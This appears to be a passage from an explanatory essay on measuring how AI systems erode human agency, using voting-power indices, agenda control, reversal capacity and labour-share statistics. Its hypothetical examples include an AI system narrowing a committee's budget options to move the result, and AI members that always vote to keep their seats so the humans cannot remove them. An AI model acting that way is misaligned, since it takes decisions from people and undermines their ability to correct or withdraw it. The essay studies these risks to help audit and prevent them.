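If Leila's four colleagues each vote yes or no with equal probability, they split evenly in 6 of 16 cases. Her vote is then decisive with probability 0.375, and her expected freedom is 1.375. If AI systems replace two of her colleagues and vote just as independently, her score doesn't change. But if both AI systems run on the same model and always vote the same way, her vote is decisive only when the other two people both vote against them. This happens a quarter of the time, so her score falls to 1.25. Whoever controls the AI systems scores 1.75, because they get their way unless all three people oppose them. Simply counting coalitions would miss these changes, since it treats the AI systems as two separate members.

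The same index can detect agenda control. The library budgets are numbered from 1, the cheapest, to 20, the most expensive, and each member prefers budgets closer to their favourite. Leila's favourite is 10, and her colleagues' favourites are 4, 8, 13 and 17. With all 20 available, budget 10 wins, because a majority prefers it to any other. If Leila wanted a different budget, she could move the result to any of the six budgets from 8 to 13, so her score is 6.

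Now suppose the AI system passes only budgets 14, 15 and 16 to the members. Leila and the members whose favourites are 4, 8 and 13 all prefer 14 to the other two, so it wins by four votes to one. It would win whatever Leila did, so her score is 1. The AI system has moved the result from 10 to 14 without casting a vote.

In a similar example from Basteck and Lojkine, all voters want the same outcome and get it, but none could have changed it alone, so they are satisfied but have no freedom. Basteck and Lojkine also prove that freedom and welfare are closely related across all the preferences people might have. They assume that a person could conceivably rank any outcome first. One decision rule then gives that person every option another rule does, whatever other people want, if and only if it leaves them at least as well off, whatever anyone wants. A voter's satisfaction with one result is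 therefore poor evidence of freedom, but a rule that would serve the voter well under any preferences has to offer real options.

These results cover only rules under which nobody can gain by misstating what they want. The budget vote qualifies because each member has one favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Many votes among three or more options don't qualify, and in those votes a measure based on how often someone's vote is decisive may overstate their freedom. The index also gives every outcome the same weight, although it ignores differences that could never matter to the person.

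Basteck and Lojkine use the same method to count the outcomes one person can bring about for others. Suppose three tenants choose from three flats in turn. The first has three options, the second two, and the third has to take what is left. If the second and third tenants have the same tastes, the first also determines which of three pairs of flats the other two get. An AI system that only sets the order therefore decides how much freedom each tenant has and how much power the tenants have over one another.

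### Whether people could take decisions back

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of human agency ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Five people who must decide unanimously also fit this description, because only all five together can decide anything. An auditor therefore has to check who belongs to the coalition. If it consists only of AI systems, people have only the say that the AI systems allow them.

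Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

Needing the AI systems' agreement could become a problem long before the end state. Suppose Leila's committee has three people and two AI systems that always vote to keep their seats. If a simple majority can change the membership, all three people have to vote for the change. If each is equally likely to vote for or against, this happens one time in eight, whereas a committee of five people voting this way would pass a proposal half the time. In Coleman's terms, the people have lost most of their power to act. If changing the membership takes four votes, they can't remove the AI systems at all.

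Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their capacity for reversal, which is their ability to restore human decision-making if they began to lose it quickly. To keep that capacity, they would have to maintain human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and ways for people to deliberate. The council could measure its capacity by running a yearly withdrawal test on a random sample of its cases. It should also check who has the legal authority to remove each AI system and how many votes that takes.

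They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. If every winning coalition on the mixed committee had to include at least two people, one person could no longer win with only the AI systems' support. But this minimum wouldn't prevent agenda control, which can occur even in an all-human committee that already meets it.

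### Indicators for a whole society

The coalition metrics are still part of a formal model. In June 2026, Boudreaux said RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. He also suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. Researchers have measured overrides in experiments and in code review, but mostly for individuals checking an AI system's work, not for whole institutions.

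Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, propose indicators for whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital. This would not show how much of the economy AI systems control, which is the relevant question, because national accounts record who receives income, not who makes decisions. If an AI system runs a factory that people own, the factory's profits count as income from capital whether the owners direct the system or have stopped paying attention.

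For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is produced mainly by AI and how common close relationships with AI are. These figures are easier to collect, but they have the weakness Krueger identified in counts of AI use. A novelist may use AI to write exactly the book they had in mind, and a platform could host only human-made videos while an AI system decides which ones people see.

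For the state, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They would also track AI's role in law, policy and security, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Laws can become more complex for many reasons unrelated to AI, so legislative complexity is a weak measure by itself. Democratic influence is the most relevant of these indicators and the hardest to measure. A researcher could study whether policy changes after voters change their minds, but would have to account for cases where politicians shaped public opinion or would have changed the policy anyway.

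Governments already publish some counts of their AI use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, cites 378 reported uses across the Department of Defense as of February 2026. One of them, Maven, detects objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual or significant activity. The analysts may make every decision that follows, but Maven influences what they look at, which is a form of agenda control. The count doesn't distinguish this kind of use from software that only schedules repairs.

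### The US labour share as a test case

The labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, is one of the few relevant indicators with a long history. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it was 53.0 percent for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These businesses produce about three-quarters of US gross domestic product. The figure is preliminary, and a revision is due on 8 December.

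Revisions to the labor share can be as large as the changes that make headlines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a record low. The third-quarter figure, 53.0 percent, was higher, and it set a new record low only because the bureau had since revised its earlier figures upwards. The definition of labor share matters more than the revisions. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy.

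The labour share is low by either definition, which matters for Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people have leverage partly because firms need their work. But a falling share doesn't by itself show that workers have lost influence. Suppose a firm sells goods worth $10 million and pays its workers $6 million. The next year, it sells $12 million worth and pays the same workers $6.6 million. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 55 percent, although the workers earn 10 percent more and may have just as much say in how the firm operates. Similarly, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent while hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 percent.

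Workers could also lose influence while the labour share held steady. A company might keep paying its managers the same salaries to approve decisions that AI systems had already made. Their pay would count as labour income even if they never changed a decision.

The fall in labor's share of income also doesn't show that AI is the cause. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. That was two decades before chatbots became common. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from workers' weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how business income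 is recorded.

The national labour share can fall even if it doesn't fall in any industry. Suppose two industries each produce half of a country's output, and workers receive 70 percent of it in one and 50 percent in the other. The national share is 60 percent. If the second industry grows to three-quarters of output and workers' share within each industry stays the same, the national share drops to 55 percent.

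Economists can separate these effects by calculating how much of a fall in the labor share comes from changes within industries and how much from shifts between them. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones, and finds that shifts between industries contributed about as much as before and that the share moved with the business cycle in a similar way. This is some evidence that the recent fall continues an older pattern, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, since the same pattern can have different causes at different times.

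To link a fall in workers' power to AI, researchers could compare similar firms that adopted it at different times. They would also need to measure workers' leverage directly, for example by recording how much output a firm loses during a strike. If AI keeps a warehouse running through a strike that would once have closed it, its workers have lost leverage, even if their pay hasn't changed.
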